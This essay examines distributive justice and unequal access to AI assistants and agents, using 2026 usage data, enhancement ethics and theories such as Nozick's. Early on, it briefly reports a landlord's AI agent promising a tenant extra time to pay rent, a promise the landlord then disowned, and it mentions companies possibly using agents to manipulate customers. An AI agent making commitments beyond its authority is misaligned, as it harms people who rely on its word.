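# Unequal access to AI cognitive augmentation: what distributive justice requires

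## What unequal access to AI augmentation means

Cognitive augmentation is increasing what a person can work out or get done by thinking. People have long used notebooks, calculators and paid experts for this, and now they also use AI. AI assistants answer questions and draft documents, while AI agents use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps on someone's behalf. Some of these systems are far more capable than others, and some people can pay to run far more of them. Distributive justice is the part of political philosophy concerned with who should have what, and why. For AI augmentation, the question is when unequal access wrongs the people who have less, and what would put that right.

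### A dispute over rent

In 2026 a landlord in south London raised the rent on David's one-bedroom flat, already about $3,400 a month, by about $24. David looked up similar flats on a property website and had an AI model draft his case, check his work and compile the evidence. An independent tribunal found that he had already been overpaying and ordered the landlord to cut the rent by about $279 a month. Wilkins (2026), in *Tenant Uses AI to Beat Down His Landlord in Court*, points out that an ordinary tenant could hardly hire a lawyer over so small a sum, while corporate landlords often have teams of them.

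Landlords also use AI, and at an apartment complex in North Carolina, an agent named Olivia handles residents' questions about rent and repairs. It emailed a tenant, Laura Mack, granting her extra time to pay $4,000 of overdue rent. *Landlord's AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman* (Landymore, 2026) reports that she received an eviction notice days later, and that the leasing office said the extension was the agent's mistake. The landlord was able to go back on its agent's promise, and Mack, who had relied on it, ended up in a hotel.

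Suppose two tenants in one building receive the same rent increase. One pays for an agent that runs on a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time. Overnight, it reads the tribunal's past decisions and compares the rents of every similar flat nearby, while a second copy checks the draft for weaknesses a landlord's lawyer would find. Her neighbour types his question into a free chatbot, gets a general letter, and hits the daily message limit before he can ask what to do about the landlord's reply. Access can differ in availability (whether one can use a system at all), quality (how capable it is) and quantity (how much of it one can run). Both tenants have AI available, but hers is more capable and she can run more of it. According to *Agentic Inequality* (2025), asymmetries of this kind strain existing legal doctrines, and without clearer rules the holders of superior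 agents may entrench their advantage.

Whether the first tenant's advantage looks unjust depends partly on who is being compared. Both tenants are probably better placed against the landlord than they would be without AI, and David's win, though only one case, suggests that cheap AI can shrink an old gap. But there is now a gap between the two tenants that did not exist before.

### How AI differs from drugs, implants and gene changes

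Philosophers debated unequal access to mental improvement well before chatbots, in the literature on the ethics of human enhancement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015), that literature usually reserves the word "enhancement" for biomedical interventions that improve people beyond what health requires, such as memory drugs, brain stimulation, surgery and genetic changes. Critics feared that if only the privileged could get them, society might split into an enhanced "genobility" and an unenhanced "genpoor".

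The encyclopedia also describes two responses to unequal equipment in sport. At the Sydney Olympics, the International Olympic Committee provided every team with the new FastSkin swimsuits. By contrast, a ski team from an equatorial country has no artificial snow to train on, and people may come to regard its handicap as unfortunate but not unjust. Much of the dispute about AI is over whether having a weaker model is an injustice to be corrected, like lacking the swimsuit, or only a misfortune, like lacking the snow.

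An AI assistant is not a biomedical intervention, so it falls outside the standard definition. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) define enhancement as technology that improves someone's functioning beyond what is normal or gives them capabilities that unenhanced humans lack. On the usual view, a calculator does neither, because it does the multiplication for us without improving our own arithmetic. Much near-term AI may be like the calculator. They therefore propose a wider category, "intellectual augmentation", which covers improvements in decision-making and mental performance whether or not the user's own functioning changes. Cognitive augmentation is broad in the same way. Erler and Müller expect the old fairness problem to return here, because people who can neither afford the technology nor get it through a school or employer might be unfairly disadvantaged in their careers and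 health.

AI augmentation differs from biomedical enhancement in several ways that have conflicting implications for justice. One difference is safety. Drugs and implants pose risks to the user's body. Erler and Müller think safety is a concern mostly for brain-computer interfaces, which connect a brain directly to a machine, and much less for AI that only gives advice. Any safety argument for withholding strong AI will therefore have to rest mainly on the danger to other people.

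AI is also easier to copy. *Enhancing Human Capabilities through Symbiotic Artificial Intelligence with Shared Sensory Experiences* (2023) makes the hopeful case that AI, being software, can reach far more people than physical enhancements, which need substantial resources and sometimes invasive procedures. The software is easy to distribute, but every running copy needs chips and electricity that somebody has to pay for. Copying also favours the rich in a way that drugs do not. A firm with enough money can set five hundred copies of an agent to work on one lawsuit, but the benefit of a memory drug doesn't keep growing with the dose.

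A person with an edited gene keeps it for life, but most users of frontier models rent them, and the supplier can raise the price, tighten the limits, replace the model or close the account. Frequent updates can help people with the least access, who may get last year's best system cheaply, but they can also widen the gap between those people and users of the newest systems. Two people with identical access in March may have very different access by September, though neither has done anything. A fair share of AI therefore has to be reasonably secure as well as large enough, whereas security was hardly an issue for surgery.

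There is also no species-typical level of AI help to use as a baseline. In medicine, one influential account holds that health care should restore people to normal functioning for their age and sex, and insurers use the line between treatment and enhancement to decide what they need not cover. Those who think everyone should have enough AI help must define "enough" some other way.

### Enhanced, or acting as if enhanced

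The philosopher Sven Nyholm asks whether using AI enhances people at all. His example is the DeepMind employee who placed the stones for the company's program AlphaGo in March 2016, when it beat the Go world champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five. The employee put each stone where AlphaGo recommended. Judged by the moves alone, he outplayed Lee, but it is hard to believe that he had become better at Go.

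One way to argue that AI enhances its users' minds is the extended mind thesis of Andy Clark and David Chalmers. They hold that a notebook or a computer can become part of someone's mind if that person relies on it constantly, can consult it easily and trusts it largely automatically. Nyholm notes that people sympathetic to the thesis hesitate to apply it to AI. Karina Vold thinks that the more independently a system works, the less sense it makes to count it as part of the user's mind, and Chalmers has suggested that ChatGPT may work too independently to qualify. AI agents are especially hard to count because their appeal is that they work independently. Nyholm also argues that a student deserves no more credit for an essay a chatbot wrote than the man who placed AlphaGo's stones deserves for beating Lee Sedol. He concludes that AI more easily lets people act as if they had better minds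 than it actually improves their minds.

For the two tenants, it matters little whether AI enhances its users or only lets them act as if enhanced. If it does enhance them, unequal access makes people unequal in ability, which was the worry about enhancement through drugs and genes. If it doesn't, unequal access still makes people unequal in what they can get done, and tribunals and employers mostly go by what people get done. The decision on the rent doesn't depend on whether the tenant or the AI did the reasoning in the submission. In either case, the neighbour with the free chatbot can ask why he should have less.

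Nyholm's question does affect how we should see the loss when a supplier cuts someone off. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with part of someone's extended mind might be a kind of assault on the person, whereas losing a rented tool is ordinarily an inconvenience. The question also affects what people can claim to deserve. If Nyholm is right about credit, a consultant who earns more because she has a better agent will find it hard to attribute the difference to talent. She may still be entitled to the money because she paid for the agent and her clients chose her, but that is a different defence from saying her talent earned it.

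### Positional and absolute benefits

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch explained why some improvements disappoint once everybody has them. One person in a crowd can see better by standing on tiptoe, but "If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better" (quoted in Drissen, *A Losing Game*). Their feet get sore, and their view is the same as before.

The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift (2006) defined a positional good as, roughly, one whose value to its holder depends on how much of it others have. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) shows that Hirsch himself used the term differently, for scarce goods in fixed or nearly fixed supply, such as Old Master paintings, beautiful landscapes and leadership jobs. The two ideas are connected because people use goods of the first kind, such as education, to compete for goods of the second kind, such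 as top jobs.

Suppose ten people apply for three good jobs. If one of them uses a frontier model to research the employers and rehearse her interviews, she will probably get a job she would otherwise have missed. If all ten do this, there are still only three jobs, and each applicant is also paying for a subscription. Once the others use the model, an applicant without it is worse off than when nobody had it, though nobody has taken anything from him.

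An absolute benefit is one whose value to its holder does not depend on what others have. Someone who uses an assistant to understand a hospital letter in her second language gains just as much whether or not her neighbours have assistants. Giving her a better one does not harm them in this respect. Taking it away would be levelling down, which means making the better-off worse off without making anyone better off.

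Many goods have both positional and non-positional value, so Drissen prefers the term "goods with positional value". A house keeps out the rain whatever the neighbours build, but it gives its owner less social standing when a bigger one goes up next door. Cass (2023), in *Positional Goods and Social Equality*, treats education the same way. It is positional as a means to employment, but a student can enjoy learning a subject without outranking anyone.

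A single conversation with an AI assistant can provide both positional and non-positional benefits. A tenant who asks about a rent notice learns what it means, when she must reply and whether she has a case. That knowledge benefits her whatever help her landlord has. The conversation also gives her an argument for the tribunal, which is worth less if the landlord's agent can answer it point by point. She might lose the hearing because the landlord has a stronger system and still be better off for having understood her position. Whether AI is positional therefore depends on what someone uses it for.

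Drissen thinks positional contests are more accurately called "win-lose" than "zero-sum", the term writers often use. One party gains only at another's expense, but the gains need not exactly equal the losses, whereas "zero-sum" strictly means that they do. They are equal in the rent dispute, at least in money, but may not be among the ten applicants, because a job can matter far more to one person than to another.

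Information can quickly change from one kind of benefit to the other. Donald Hirsch, the economist's son, wrote in the University of Ferrara's *Note Biografiche* that knowledge can be "the ultimate positional good" where knowledge is power, but that anything reducible to data now travels the world at no extra cost. His example was MIT, which announced that it would put its course materials online for anyone but stressed that this was not an MIT education. AI companies that give away one model and sell a better one are in much the same position.

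### What a theory of justice has to settle

A theory of distributive justice has to define what is being distributed before it can determine whether the shares are fair. This might be subscriptions, hours of use of an AI system of a given strength, what people can do with those hours, or how their lives go as a result. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1997) warned against treating equal benefits as equal amounts of resources, because the same increase in resources usually does more for someone who has little. With AI, the person who has less could gain either more or less from the same access. For example, two tenants with the same AI agent may get very unequal help from it if one of them does not know what to ask.

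*Agentic Inequality* discusses a proposal for "universal basic agency", which treats access to AI agents as a primary good, John Rawls's term for a resource that is useful whatever a person's aims are. Even under this proposal, formal availability is not enough, because people must be able to use agents good enough to make a real difference to them. Others focus on relations between people rather than on the resource itself. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) cites Adam Smith's example of the linen shirt and leather shoes that a person in eighteenth-century Britain needed in order to meet others as equals, and suggests that access to technology plays a similar role today.

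A theory also needs a standard for judging the shares. The tenant with the free chatbot might complain that he has too little to defend his home, that his neighbour has so much more, or that his landlord can now push him around. Or he may have no complaint, provided that nobody cheated or coerced him. The main views of justice in this area differ on which of these matters most, and a policy that meets one standard can fail another. Giving every tenant a decent free agent, for instance, would answer the complaint about having too little but might do nothing about the landlord's five hundred copies.

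If the tenant does have a claim, someone must owe him something. That could be the AI supplier, which controls the price and can switch the service off, or the state, which runs the tribunal. The state could pay for tenants' AI, or simplify the procedure until a better agent makes little difference. The question is harder across borders, because no single government answers to everyone affected. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* allows that duties of justice over technology may arise from the luck of being born in one country rather than another, and argues that they also arise from the way the world economy works. If they arise from luck of birth, people in rich countries might owe access to strangers they have no dealings with. If they arise from the world economy, more of the burden would fall on the firms and governments that shape world trade and profit from it.

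## Who can use which AI systems in 2026

The tenant with the free chatbot has a stronger complaint if he is one of the few people without good AI. How many people have it depends on what counts as access. *Agentic Inequality*, by Matthew Sharp, Omer Bilgin, Iason Gabriel and Lewis Hammond, distinguishes availability, quality and quantity, and breaks the first two down further.

An AI agent is structurally available to someone if a company offers it where they live, the law permits it and the local infrastructure can support it. It is accessible if they can actually use it, given its price, its language and their computer skills. Some people have access to a model but not to a working agent, because an agent also needs good software around the model, and only a few providers supply that software.

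Quality covers an agent's core intelligence (its knowledge, reasoning and planning), speed, reliability, use of tools, and disposition (how it tends to behave). An aggressive agent might do well in a negotiation and badly on a help desk. These qualities can improve separately, so a free assistant could come to reason as well as a paid one and still be unable to file the tenant's form with the tribunal. Sharp and his co-authors expect core intelligence and tool use to matter most for inequality, because core intelligence determines which hard tasks an agent can do and tool use determines whether it can act as well as advise.

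Several modest agents can outperform one better agent, particularly if they use different models or instructions. Near-identical copies soon start repeating each other's work, so a landlord with five hundred copies of one agent may gain much less than five hundred times the benefit of a single copy.

### Why agents may differ from earlier tools

Someone with twenty AI agents is more like a manager with staff, setting goals while the agents work in parallel, whereas someone with a better word processor still has to write the letter. Sharp and his co-authors think this makes inequality in agents different from earlier digital divides, and some usage data supports them. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, compared how people produce a blog post or article with its different products in its June report on usage. The median conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in its chat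 product and Cowork, its agent for office tasks, while the median session in Claude Code, its agent for programmers, contained a single human prompt.

The other difference Sharp and his co-authors see is that agents can compete directly. A tenant's agent and a landlord's agent might negotiate a rent faster than either person could follow, and the person with the better agent might get the better deal. They also worry about companies using agents to manipulate customers on a scale no human sales team could match, though they think widely available consumer agents could counter this by comparing prices and flagging deceptive offers.

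Neither delegation nor direct competition between machines is wholly new. Rich people have always delegated by hiring staff, and computer programs have traded against one another in financial markets for decades. Agents could change how many people can delegate and how many everyday disputes have machines acting for both sides. Sharp and his co-authors acknowledge that societies already tolerate large differences in access to lawyers and financial advisers, and they leave open whether access to agents should meet a stricter standard. They also describe automated negotiation and large-scale delegation as "novel and largely unmeasured". The case for direct competition is therefore still mostly a prediction, while some data already supports the case for delegation.

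### Who uses AI at all

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February, in which 49% said they used a chatbot. The share was 41% among lower-income adults, 49% among middle-income adults and 66% among upper-income adults. The gap by age was larger, with 66% of adults under 30 using chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. The report's breakdown does not cover education. The marketing blog Digital Applied (2026) cites a 2025 Brookings analysis in which 67% of people with a bachelor's degree had used generative AI for personal purposes, compared with 57% of adults overall, but these figures are second-hand.

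The broadest cross-country figures come from Microsoft, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI by scaling up anonymised activity on its own platforms to each country's population. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) cautions that coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Microsoft (2026) put the share at 27.5% in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South for the first quarter of 2026. The figures rose to 28.8% and 16.2% in the second quarter, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The United Arab Emirates ranked first, with about seven in ten people of working age using AI, while the United States, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, ranked 21st at 33%. Pew's American figure is much higher than Microsoft's, at least partly because Pew asked people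 whether they ever use a chatbot, while Microsoft estimates use within a particular period.

User counts also don't measure how much each person uses AI. Anthropic calculated in 2025 that Singapore's use of Claude was 4.6 times what would be expected from its working-age population, while India's was 0.27 times and Nigeria's 0.2 times. Singapore's use per working-age person was therefore 23 times Nigeria's. The ratio for all AI could be quite different, because people in some countries may prefer another company's product. Anthropic (2026) found in its March report that the top 20 countries accounted for 48% of Claude use adjusted for population, up from 45% in its previous report. Within the United States, by contrast, states with little use were catching up, and at the current pace states would reach roughly equal use per person in five to nine years.

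Income predicts much of the difference in AI use between countries. Anthropic found that a country with 1% higher GDP per person had, on average, 0.7% higher use of Claude. But richer countries also have better internet connections and more office jobs, so the correlation doesn't show that subscription prices hold back people in poorer countries. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimated in 2025 that nearly four billion people lacked the basics needed to use AI, such as electricity, an internet connection and a computer, so even a free chatbot would be no use to them.

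Language is another barrier. After adjusting for income and internet access, the same Microsoft report still found lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text for models to learn from. In early 2026, use grew quickly in South Korea, Thailand and Japan, which Microsoft attributed partly to models getting better at Asian languages. If that is right, a company can widen access without cutting its price by improving its model in a neglected language.

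### What free and paid plans provide

Most leading assistants have a free version for people who can get online. Michigan Public's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026) reports that, as of June, free ChatGPT users could send the default model 10 messages every five hours before being moved to a weaker one. That allowed about 48 messages a day for someone who came back at every reset, day and night. The $20 monthly plan allowed up to 1,280 a day, about 27 times as many, along with smarter models and extra features. One user, Pam Dean, recalled running out of messages on a free plan in the middle of a task and now subscribes to two services. *Paid AI Use Edges Into U.S. Households as $20 Plans Gain Traction*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, lists plans for heavier use, such as ChatGPT Pro and Claude Max, at $100.

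These limits show how long a free user can keep the better model, but not how much better its answers are. To learn whether the neighbour's letter to the tribunal would be worse than the subscriber's, researchers would have to give both plans the same tasks and mark the results. *Agentic Inequality* lists such tests, along with controlled contests between stronger and weaker agents, among the indicators that researchers still need as of August 2026. A subscription could matter a great deal for a complicated legal submission and hardly at all for a polite letter asking for an explanation.

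Subscribers' choice of model is indirect evidence that model quality matters for some work. Paid Claude accounts can use every class of model that Anthropic offers to subscribers. In February 2026, paid users chose Opus, then the most capable class, for 55% of programming and mathematical tasks but 45% of educational ones. In the June report, Opus ran 54% of Claude Code sessions and 10% of conversations in chat and Cowork. People seem to save the strongest model for difficult or valuable work, though habit and default settings also affect these figures.

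Richer and poorer users also tend to use different assistants. According to The Decoder's *Survey finds Claude's weekly active users in the US skew far wealthier*, 80% of American adults who use Claude live in households earning over $100,000 a year, compared with 37% of those who use Meta AI. Counting everyone who uses "a chatbot" therefore misses some of the difference between income groups. This doesn't prove that the richer group has better AI, since Claude is popular with programmers, who are well paid.

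Advertising could also make free and cheaper AI services less impartial than more expensive ones. OpenAI has been testing adverts with free users and subscribers to its cheaper Go plan. The company says that it labels them clearly and that they don't influence ChatGPT's answers. Sarah Womer, who subscribes to several services, told Michigan Public that she still worried AI companies might skew their models towards advertisers, and she researches products on a paid service without adverts. If that happened, people who couldn't pay for such a service would get advice skewed towards advertisers.

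### How much AI people and firms run

The largest differences in the amount of AI use are probably between firms and households. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. As agents spread, the company produced more code per person and closed more sales per salesperson. Anthropic published this study of its own staff, and few other firms have rebuilt their work around agents to the same degree, so the ratio suggests only what is possible for a company at the frontier.

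Wilmers and colleagues also found that human attention had become the limit on using agents. Reading everything that their agents produced would take even non-technical employees half the working week, and staff had begun building tools just to keep track of it. Being able to afford more agents may therefore be less of an advantage, since agents that nobody checks may be of little use. Large organisations may still benefit more, because they can assign many people to supervise agents, while a tenant with a job and a hearing next week has little time to do so.

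Usage also tends to rise with the value of the work. Companies measure usage in tokens, the small chunks of text a model reads and writes. In Anthropic's June data, work conversations involving tasks typical of the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those involving tasks typical of the worst-paid third. There were large exceptions, such as pharmacists, who earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks used only about a twentieth as many tokens. The conversations are also grouped by task rather than by person, so a student practising a marketing plan would count with the marketing managers.

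No comparable data cover whole populations. *Agentic Inequality* proposes tracking how many agents people deploy by income and region. Without those figures, surveys count someone who asks for a recipe once a month the same as someone who runs agents all day.

### Why so few households pay

About 3% of Bank of America's customer households paid for AI services in February 2026, according to Bank of America Institute's *Not quite mAInstream* (2026). Michigan Public reported the figure in June as the share of American households, but the data cover only the bank's customers. PNC, another bank, found about 2%, up roughly 155% in a year, according to CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*. Of the paying Bank of America households, about 60% spent $20 a month or less and 7% spent over $100.

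These figures understate how many people use paid AI. The bank identifies AI companies by the name on the payment, so it may miss subscriptions bought through a phone's app store, and it misses what employers buy. The polling firm Ipsos (2026) asked 373 Americans who used AI for work how they got it. A third used a service that their employer paid for or provided, half used their own subscription or no subscription, and 11% used both. For many workers, access to the better systems depends on their employer, and they may lose it when they change jobs.

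The data vendor Consumer Edge, which tracks card payments, found that about 5% of people earning over $150,000 paid for AI in early 2026, compared with about 2.4% in the lowest income group. The gap in percentage points had nearly doubled in a year, but the ratio hardly changed because the share paying had roughly doubled in every group. The gap between the Global North and South has changed in the same way.

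| Groups compared | Earlier shares | Later shares | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI: Global North and South, first and second quarter of 2026 | 27.5% and 15.4% | 28.8% and 16.2% | 12.1, then 12.6 | 1.8, then 1.8 |
| Paying for AI in the US: highest and lowest income groups, early 2025 and early 2026 | about 2.5% and 1.1% | about 5% and 2.4% | 1.4, then 2.6 | 2.3, then 2.1 |

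Price can explain only a small part of why Americans don't subscribe. If money were no obstacle and the poorest households bought AI as often as the richest, the share paying would rise only from 2.4% to 5%. That assumption could be wrong, though, because high earners may already get AI from their employers, and people who can't afford a lawyer might have more use for a good agent than people who can. Americans do buy other subscriptions. *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that roughly 25% of households in the PNC data paid for streaming.

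Price is even less likely to explain why some Americans don't use chatbots at all, since free ones exist. Six in ten of the non-users Gottfried and colleagues surveyed gave lack of interest as a major reason, and many mentioned privacy or inaccuracy. Fewer than a third cited not knowing how to use chatbots. The survey didn't include cost among its five possible reasons, so it can't show how many people are put off by the price of a device or an internet connection.

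Awareness of chatbots differs by income. A fifth of lower-income adults had heard nothing about them, compared with 4% of upper-income adults. These people haven't chosen to go without chatbots. Assuming none of them use chatbots, they account for up to a third of lower-income non-users but only about one in eight upper-income non-users.

Even people who have chosen between the free and paid versions may know little about the one they didn't choose. Jim Arnold, who pays for ChatGPT and has never tried the free version, wondered whether the subscription was worth it. He asked ChatGPT, which advised him to keep it. A free user who has never seen the paid model's work is hardly better able to judge whether to subscribe.

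Skill is harder to separate from other factors. In its March report, Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, or about 4 points after controlling for the task, model and country. They may have learned by practice, but they may also have been better from the start, and people who got poor results may have left. Claude judged which conversations succeeded, so the measure could also reflect something other than how useful the answers were.

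Choice and awareness probably explain more of the current gap among Americans than price does. That may not hold in countries where $20 is a much larger part of a monthly wage, unless prices keep falling. It may also change in the United States. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT at OpenAI, told Michigan Public that there would probably always be a free ChatGPT, but he did not promise a free version of its successor, which he expects to be an agent that works as a personal assistant. That agent may be too expensive to offer for free. A tenant who had been content with free advice might then have to pay for an agent to file an appeal.

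## First view: let falling prices and free exchange spread access

If ChatGPT's successor is too expensive to give away, the tenant who pays will have it and her neighbour won't, at least for a while. People who would leave access to the market can defend that position in three ways. She may be entitled to whatever she buys with her own money. Her subscription may help bring the price down until he can afford one too. And he may gain from what she does with the agent even if he never has one. Someone can accept any of these defences without the others. Most of the philosophers discussed below rely on falling prices and shared gains, and they accept public subsidies for the poor. Robert Nozick, who argued from entitlement, rejected such subsidies in a society where people had acquired their property justly.

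### What people may do with their own money

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick argued that whether a distribution is just depends on how people got what they have, not on how much each person has. People may acquire things that nobody owns, and they may sell or give away what they own, without force or fraud. If somebody breaks these rules, a principle of rectification requires correcting the wrong. If nobody breaks them, the resulting distribution is just, because "Whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just."

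His best-known example starts from whatever distribution the reader thinks fair. A million people then each pay an extra 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends the season $250,000 richer. The fans were entitled to their quarters and chose to spend them this way, and people who stayed at home still have all they had before. To preserve the original distribution, the state would have to forbid such payments or repeatedly take the money back.

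An AI company's subscribers are like Chamberlain's fans. People who buy the $100 plan think it is worth the price, and a neighbour who uses the free chatbot keeps everything he had. Nozick would say that neither the company nor its subscribers have wronged the neighbour, and that taxing them to buy him an agent would make them work for his benefit. Nozick considered taxes on earnings "on a par with forced labor".

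Nozick's one limit on ownership was that acquiring something must not leave other people worse off than if it had stayed unowned. Nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge what they like. But a researcher who makes a new drug from ordinary chemicals may sell it on any terms, because everyone else can still get the chemicals. An AI developer looks more like the researcher than the owner of the water hole. That would change if a few companies bought up nearly all the chips their rivals needed, since Nozick thought it equally wrong to buy up all the drinking water. Losing a job to an applicant with a better model would not breach this limit, because he didn't regard ordinary competition as making people worse off in the relevant sense.

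Nozick's conclusion holds only if people's starting holdings are just, and many fortunes go back to conquest, slavery or fraud. He admitted this, and wrote that nobody could use his theory to condemn a particular scheme of transfers unless it was clear that past injustice couldn't justify it. So in the actual world, his theory doesn't rule out paying for poor people's AI, but it does restrict the reasons for doing so. The neighbour would have to show that he lacks money because of a past wrong, since needing an agent wouldn't be enough.

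How the companies got their models is also open to question, because they trained them on the writing of millions of people who never agreed to it. Copying a blog post leaves its author with the post, and human writers have always learned from others without paying them. But some translators and illustrators now compete with systems trained on their own work, and some companies didn't buy the books they used. In 2025, in a case that authors brought against Anthropic, the US judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use but building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

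A settlement like that compensates writers for particular books, so the neighbour, who has never published anything, gets nothing. He could claim instead that the companies drew on a common stock of language and knowledge in which everyone has a share. Nozick could reply that the stock is still there for anyone to use. Even if the claim succeeded, it would be a more direct argument for paying people than for giving them agents. If shares depended on how much people had contributed, most of the money would go to people who had written a lot online in widely used languages. People in Malawi and Laos, where the lack of digital text already makes AI less useful, would get very little.

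### Waiting for the price to fall

The argument from falling prices starts from the fact that a new technology costs a great deal to develop and much less to reproduce. The supplier first sells to people who will pay a high price, which covers the development. Then its costs fall and rivals arrive, so it has to look for customers with less to spend. If early buyers weren't allowed to go first, there might be nothing for anyone else to buy later. This argument does not depend on anyone deserving their money.

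The philosopher Allen Buchanan thinks that whether falling prices spread access depends on the technology. He told Andersen (2012), in *Get Ready For Cognitive Enhancement*, that brain implants and genetic engineering could stay so expensive that they caused serious inequality. He was more hopeful about pills, pointing out in the full interview that Wal-Mart sold more than 130 off-patent drugs for four dollars a month each. He also cited mobile phones, which reached hundreds of millions of people faster than anyone had expected. The writer Ramez Naam has gone further, arguing in a talk reported by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that phones became cheap so quickly that they removed most of the worry about a "digital divide".

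The philosopher Walter Veit uses similar reasoning against what he calls the inequality objection, which he breaks into three premises: enhancement worsens existing inequalities, inequality harms society, and governments should prohibit new technologies that harm society. He disputes all three, arguing that if an enhancement raises people's earnings, banks will lend them the money for it, as they do for education, and employers may provide it, as they do coffee. Even if inequality grows, one enhanced scientist who finds a cure could do enough good to outweigh the harm. A ban would move the trade to a black market, as Prohibition did with alcohol in the United States, and only richer people might be able to afford the enhancement. Buchanan, Cole and Keohane (2009), in *Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation*, add that research prohibited in one country tends to move to another.

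Veit's argument is strong against a ban, but few people propose banning AI assistants because they are unequally shared. It gives less reason to expect markets to reach everyone. Employers do pay for AI, as a third of the workers in the Ipsos poll reported, but they choose who gets it and what for, and a tenant can't count on using her company's agent against her landlord. Banks lend for things that raise a borrower's income, and an agent that explains hospital letters to a pensioner won't do that. Veit himself suggests state funding as a remedy and thinks that people born rich enough to buy enhancements have a very weak claim to deserve the results.

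Bostrom and Sandberg (2009), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, are also cautious about relying on falling prices alone. They say it matters whether enhancers turn out to be expensive, like good schools, or cheap, like caffeine, and that government can influence which. Regulation can raise prices and create black markets, while competition, public information and subsidies for disadvantaged people can widen access. They expect legal enhancers to become cheaper and safer over time, but say some useful ones may stay out of many people's reach without public money.

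Mobile phones are the strongest example of diffusion, with more subscriptions in the world now than people. Fixed broadband is a much weaker one. The International Telecommunication Union counts fewer than one line per hundred people in low-income countries and more than thirty in high-income ones. Higher education has also spread slowly. By UNESCO's figures, enrolment in sub-Saharan Africa equals about a tenth of the university-age population, compared with more than three-quarters in Europe and North America.

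Costs explain much of the difference. One phone mast can serve a whole district, and customers can buy a few minutes at a time. A broadband company has to run a cable to each home, and the last house on the road costs as much to connect as the first. Universities need teachers' time, which doesn't get cheaper, and their students give up years of wages.

A chatbot is more like a mobile phone, since it runs on a device that many people already own and each new user costs the supplier little. An agent that works through the night on a legal case is more like broadband or a university, because every case uses more computing and takes someone's time to check. So one AI company could reach billions of people with simple advice while its agents stayed with firms and richer households. Falling prices for a given level of performance would reduce the computing cost but not the time needed for checking.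 Usage so far fits a slow spread, since it is growing in the Global South but hardly catching up with the North.

The comparison with Wal-Mart's drugs is also weaker than it looks. A drug patent expires after a fixed term and describes how to make the drug, so other manufacturers can copy it. A developer that keeps its model secret can sell it for as long as it likes and then retire it without rivals ever learning how it worked. Last year's frontier model becomes cheap only if its owner keeps offering it or a competitor builds something as good.

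Even if prices fall reliably, they might fall too late for people who need AI in order to compete. Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, argues that if enhancements kept improving quickly, each group of enhanced people would risk losing out to the next in an "enhanced rat race". Similarly, the neighbour might get today's frontier model next year, only to find that the landlord's agent already had a better one. He would still understand his lease better than before. The argument from diffusion therefore works much better for absolute benefits than for positional ones.

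### Gains that reach other people

Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues, in *Enhancement and Civic Virtue*, report Buchanan's complaint that critics assume enhancement mainly benefits the person enhanced, by helping them beat other people. He answers that many enhancements would raise productivity, by which he means how well we use existing resources to create things we value. Literacy, better farming and the rule of law all did this. An extra qualification may help one applicant beat another to a job, but an educated worker also makes colleagues more productive and may help to develop a medicine that strangers use.

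If so, governments have reasons of their own to spread enhancements. They already pay for schools partly because an educated workforce makes a country richer, and Buchanan expects them to subsidise a safe and effective brain-stimulation device on the same grounds. Enhancement can also have network effects, becoming more useful to each person as more people have it. Literacy, for example, is more useful when billions of other people can read and write. Rich people would then have a selfish reason to want poor people enhanced. AI agents could have network effects when they arrange deliveries or meetings with one another. But in a dispute with a tenant, a landlord is better off if the tenant has no agent.

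Buchanan is not a free-market purist. A review of his book *Beyond Humanity?* (2011) notes that he calls his position "anti-anti-enhancement". With Cole and Keohane, he warns that productivity can exclude people. If most people used enhancements to work together in complex new ways, those without them might be unable to take part in their society's main forms of work. They would in effect become disabled, and the three think justice would require including them, just as it requires ramps at a courthouse.

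In *Human Genetic Enhancements*, Bostrom (2003) distinguishes positional goods from absolute benefits, which offers a way to decide which enhancements deserve public money. Height is a positional good. Taller men tend to earn more and seem more attractive, so a parent might reasonably pay for two extra inches, but the money would be wasted if every parent did the same. Health is mostly an absolute benefit, and one person's good health also protects the neighbours from infection.

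Economists would say that an extra inch of height has a negative externality, meaning that it harms people other than the one who chose it, and that being free of a contagious disease has a positive one, meaning that it benefits others. Bostrom says that in a simple world governments would tax enhancements with negative externalities and subsidise those with positive ones. Intelligence has both kinds. A cleverer person may take a job that somebody else would have got, but may also pay more tax and solve problems that affect everyone. If the benefits to others outweigh the harms, Bostrom sees a case for subsidising intelligence enhancement as well as permitting it. He thinks governments should not encourage enhancements that only help people outrank others, and might even discourage spending on them with a progressive consumption tax.

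This is hard to apply to AI products, because the same subscription can provide both kinds of benefit, and taxing it would discourage both. A government could more sensibly subsidise particular services, such as tutoring or help with medical letters, and deal with wasteful competition where it happens. For instance, a rent tribunal could limit the length of submissions so that neither side gained by having AI agents write hundreds of pages.

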